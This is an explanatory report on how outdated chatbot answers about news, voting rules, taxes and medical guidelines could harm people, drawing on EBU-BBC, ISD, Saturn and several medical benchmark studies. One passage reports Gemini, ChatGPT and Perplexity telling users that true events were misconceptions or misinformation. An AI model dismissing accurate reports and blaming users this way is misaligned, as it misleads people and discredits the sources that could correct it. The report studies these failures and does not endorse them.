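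Of these replies, 45 percent had at least one significant fault, most often in their sourcing, and 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy. The accuracy problems included outdated facts, invented details, altered quotations and misread sources. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't count it separately.

Results for individual questions suggest that chatbots have more trouble with facts that change. Not counting sourcing problems, 47 percent of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9 percent of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had kept rising for weeks after the earthquake in March 2025, while the number of hosts stayed the same.

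The question "Who is the Pope?" produced the clearest outdated answers. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. ChatGPT still named Francis on 28 May, Gemini on 29 May and Copilot on 30 May, although Copilot also gave the date of his death. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* puts ChatGPT's error several months after the death, but by the test dates all three answers came 37 to 39 days after it.

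The length of the delay is weak evidence of the cause. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone will name the wrong pope five weeks or five months after the election, while a successful search would have corrected it within hours. RNZ's *Artificial Intelligence not reliable news source, European media study says* (2025) correctly reports that three of the four platforms got the pope wrong, but the EBU gives only one wrong answer from each, which doesn't show how often they made the mistake.

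When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article was real and came from a reputable source, but Copilot presented news that was almost 20 years old as current.

The study measured the quality of answers, not their effects on readers. Believing that Francis is still pope will seldom do anyone much harm. A false report of a vaccine trial could do more if it persuaded someone to put off a precaution, but the EBU gives no example of this. The broadcasters also fear for their reputations. In a separate BBC survey, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. They were predicting their own reactions, though, and may act differently in practice.

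### Elections

An outdated answer about voting can make someone lose their vote. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, tested this risk before the US elections of November 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and put them to six chatbots in English and Spanish, with web search available. They collected 2,400 replies in June 2026. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones, such as when to post a ballot, and five contained misleading claims about election fraud.

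On the ordinary questions in English, 71 percent of the replies were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were inaccurate in some other way.

DeepSeek V4 Pro may account for about half of the outdated answers. The researchers report that 20 percent of its English replies relied on past elections. If that figure refers to the 150 ordinary questions, DeepSeek gave 30 of the roughly 54 outdated replies from all six chatbots, and the other five would average only about 3 percent. DeepSeek also gave the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 replies, so it seems to have had the wrong year as well as old rules.

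The harm from an outdated rule depends on whether it was stricter or more lenient than the current one. The table gives four examples from the study. The last column is an estimate of what would happen to a voter who followed the old information.

| State | Outdated answer | Correct in 2026 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature | Five calendar days | The ballot may not count |
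| Arizona | The primary is on 4 August | 21 July | The voter misses the primary |
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope is enough to disqualify a postal ballot | It is not, after a 2025 court ruling | The voter takes more care than necessary |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over | The voter has to find another witness |

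The Arizona signature deadline is the most worrying case because five of the six chatbots got it wrong. The election was on Tuesday, 3 November, so the deadline of five calendar days fell on Sunday, 8 November. Five business days would have ended on Tuesday, 10 November. A voter who counted business days and planned to fix a signature on Monday, 9 November, would have been too late.

Outdated answers can be hard to distinguish from other errors. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late, and the researchers classify this as an inaccuracy. But the previous year's elections were on 4 November 2025, so the chatbot may have reused that date and changed only the year.

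In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 percent. Outdated and inaccurate answers together rose from 12 to 18 percent, but omissions caused nearly two thirds of the decline. Spanish speakers were therefore more likely to get an old rule, and much more likely to get a correct rule with a necessary deadline or exception left out.

Some of these errors probably occurred because the chatbot didn't search. Only a third of the replies without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish replies without citations were. In Arizona, however, even the best chatbot gave accurate and complete answers only 70 percent of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard for all the chatbots to find. They advise election offices to look for old pages and documents that are still online.

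These figures probably overstate the problem nationwide, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six chatbots through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps. No voters took part, so the study can't show whether anybody missed a deadline or lost a vote.

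Google appears to have become more cautious with such questions. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, apparently more often for election questions than for others. A link can still lead to an old page, but the reader can see the source and may notice its date.

### Money

The widely reported figure that AI models fail 57 percent of financial questions comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in the failings of general chatbots. It asked each model 121 questions, five times each, about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. The 57 percent figure covers about 10,300 answers from 17 current models.

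Saturn marked an answer as a failure if it left out any required figure, rule, warning or deadline, even if everything it contained was correct. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the shares for four types of failure. The last column below converts them into shares of all answers.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
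|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used out-of-date regulatory guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Only about 135 of the 10,300 answers failed because of outdated guidance, and invented rules were more than twice as common. The number of outdated answers may be higher, because these four types cover only 64 percent of the failures. An old tax rate, for example, might have counted as a wrong figure instead. Even so, the 57 percent mostly reflects other problems, so citing it as evidence about outdated information would be misleading.

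In the study's best-known example of a loss, which is hypothetical, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, misexplained a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost a saver £17,500. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes this as a loss the mistake "would have triggered", but no saver acted on the answer. The reports don't say that the rule was outdated.

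金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' coverage, cites Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell, who said that some advisers had heard from clients who wanted to know whether following an AI's unusual suggestions had caused problems. This suggests that some people act on such answers, but the account gives no number of clients, no amounts and no evidence that outdated rules were to blame.

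An outdated tax threshold could cost someone money. In Britain, people could make £12,300 in gains before paying capital gains tax in the 2022–23 tax year, but by 2025–26 the allowance was £3,000. Someone who relied on the old figure and sold shares at a gain of £12,000 in 2025–26 would expect to pay nothing but would owe tax on £9,000, which comes to £2,160 at the higher rate of 24 percent.

An outdated share price is less likely to cause a loss than an outdated tax allowance, although the price can be much further off, because a broker normally shows the current price before the customer confirms an order. Banks do the same for exchange rates. An old tax allowance may go unnoticed until the tax authority sends a bill.

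### Health

Pęzik and colleagues came across an outdated health answer while testing models for *LLMLagBench*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, an indirect question about whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older US workplace standards, which allow higher levels. It didn't mention that the European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in 2024, or that its information might be out of date.

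The European rule was newer than the model's published cutoff of December 2023, so Llama could hardly have learned it. The example shows how a chatbot can give a less protective threshold in health advice, but a single answer can't show how often this happens. The European limit also applies only to workers in the EU.

Larger tests use medical guidance that has changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which a later review of the research had reached a different verdict. Eight models from 2023 to early 2025 gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would give the outdated one a third of the time, so the models' explanations are better evidence that they rely on outdated research. The researchers read many of these explanations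 and found that old studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding other wrong answers. It used 721 questions about official treatment guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible answers that matched neither version, and "I don't know". The table shows four of the models. The remaining answers were invalid.

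| Model | Current guidance | Superseded guidance | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation about ten times as often as each of the two other wrong answers. Random guessing would have produced equal numbers of each, so most of these errors probably come from old guidance in the model's memory. GPT-4o gave superseded guidance less than half as often as GPT-4.1 because it more often said it didn't know, but it also gave the current recommendation much less often.

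Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines appear in more of the training data than new ones. Search didn't solve the problem. With two research assistants that could look things up, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 percent to a gain of 14 percent.

Some older advice also still matches newer guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models sometimes followed recommendations published after the models were released. In one case, advice in a 2025 guideline on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery may already have been available in a 2019 paper.

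Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, included every important part of the change in 77.9 percent of its answers. Another model judged 91.6 percent of Sol's answers to be clinically correct, which leaves about 144 judged incorrect.

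The researchers counted outdated advice in detail only for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Outdated advice remained in 5.9 percent of its answers, while 19.8 percent were clinically incorrect, so outdated advice can account for at most three in ten of the incorrect answers. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated advice to 4.3 percent.

Two doctors checked 300 of the answers and found the same pattern. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those also clinically wrong. So the errors can be medically serious, but no patient received the advice. The other medical tests also assessed answers without following patients.

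### Why these errors are hard to catch

An outdated rule can look as exact as a current one. A voter who reads a deadline of "five business days" with no date attached can't tell whether the rule is from last month or from two elections ago.

Checking an outdated answer can seem to confirm it. An old deadline may still be on several official websites because it used to be correct, whereas an invented one probably won't be on any. To catch the error, the reader has to find a current page and recognise that it is newer. A citation can create the same false confidence. Copilot's link for the vaccine trial led to a real BBC article, and only someone who opened it and noticed the date would have found the mistake.

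A detailed explanation can make outdated advice more convincing. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. For some tumours that surgeons can't remove, US guidelines now favour immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment over the once-routine body scan with radioactive iodine. A model could still recommend the scan and justify it with reasons that were sound under the old guidelines. A patient would have no way to tell that the reasoning was out of date.

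The chatbot may also blame the user or misinformation, which discredits the reports that could correct its error. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films or misinformation had confused the user. Two astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. ChatGPT and Perplexity also blamed misinformation when they denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

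Gemini's reply may have come from outdated knowledge. The BBC's part of the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and RTP probably tested the same model. When Pęzik and colleagues tested that model, its answers about news got much worse for events after mid-June 2024. The astronauts launched on 5 June, but most reports about their delayed return came after mid-June.

### How much harm is likely?

The total harm depends on four quantities:

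expected harm = number of answers × share that are outdated × share that people act on without checking × average loss

The studies measure the second quantity, and usage surveys help with the first. The other two are almost unknown. If people ask chatbots a million questions about voting and 6 percent of the answers are outdated, as in the English test, they get 60,000 outdated answers. If one in 100 of those causes someone to lose their vote, 600 people are affected, compared with six if the rate is one in 10,000. The study doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

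There are good reasons to expect the harm to be modest. Many outdated answers are trivial or easy to check, and several of the old election rules were stricter than the new ones. Most major assistants can now search, and the best do much better than average. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the ordinary election questions in English. Only about 7 percent of people used AI assistants for news each week in 2025, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited by the EBU.

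Chatbots can also do good that may outweigh the harm from their errors. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending patterns that are optimal in standard economic models. A person who saves more because of a chatbot may be better off overall even if it gets one allowance wrong.

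However, the election errors occurred with search available, and some of the medical ones occurred with the new guideline in the prompt. Many people also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a figure that 60 percent of Americans read AI summaries in search results. Developers can't assume that readers will check these answers. In the BBC's survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

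The share of chatbot replies with significant accuracy problems in BBC tests fell from 31 percent in December 2024 to 25 percent in mid-2025. The first round had only 362 replies and the second had 237, so the drop could be due to chance.

People who use free chatbots probably face the greatest risk. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63 percent of the time and paid ones 49 percent, though these figures cover every type of failure, not only outdated answers. People who can't afford a subscription are also less likely to have an accountant or adviser who would notice an outdated rule.

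None of these studies traces a lost vote, a financial loss or an injury to an outdated answer. They weren't designed to, so they can't show that such harm is rare either. Many cases would be hard to detect. A voter whose ballot didn't count may never learn why, and someone who relied on an old allowance may blame themselves. Election offices, tax authorities and hospitals could start to fill this gap by asking people who missed a deadline or followed old advice where they got their information.
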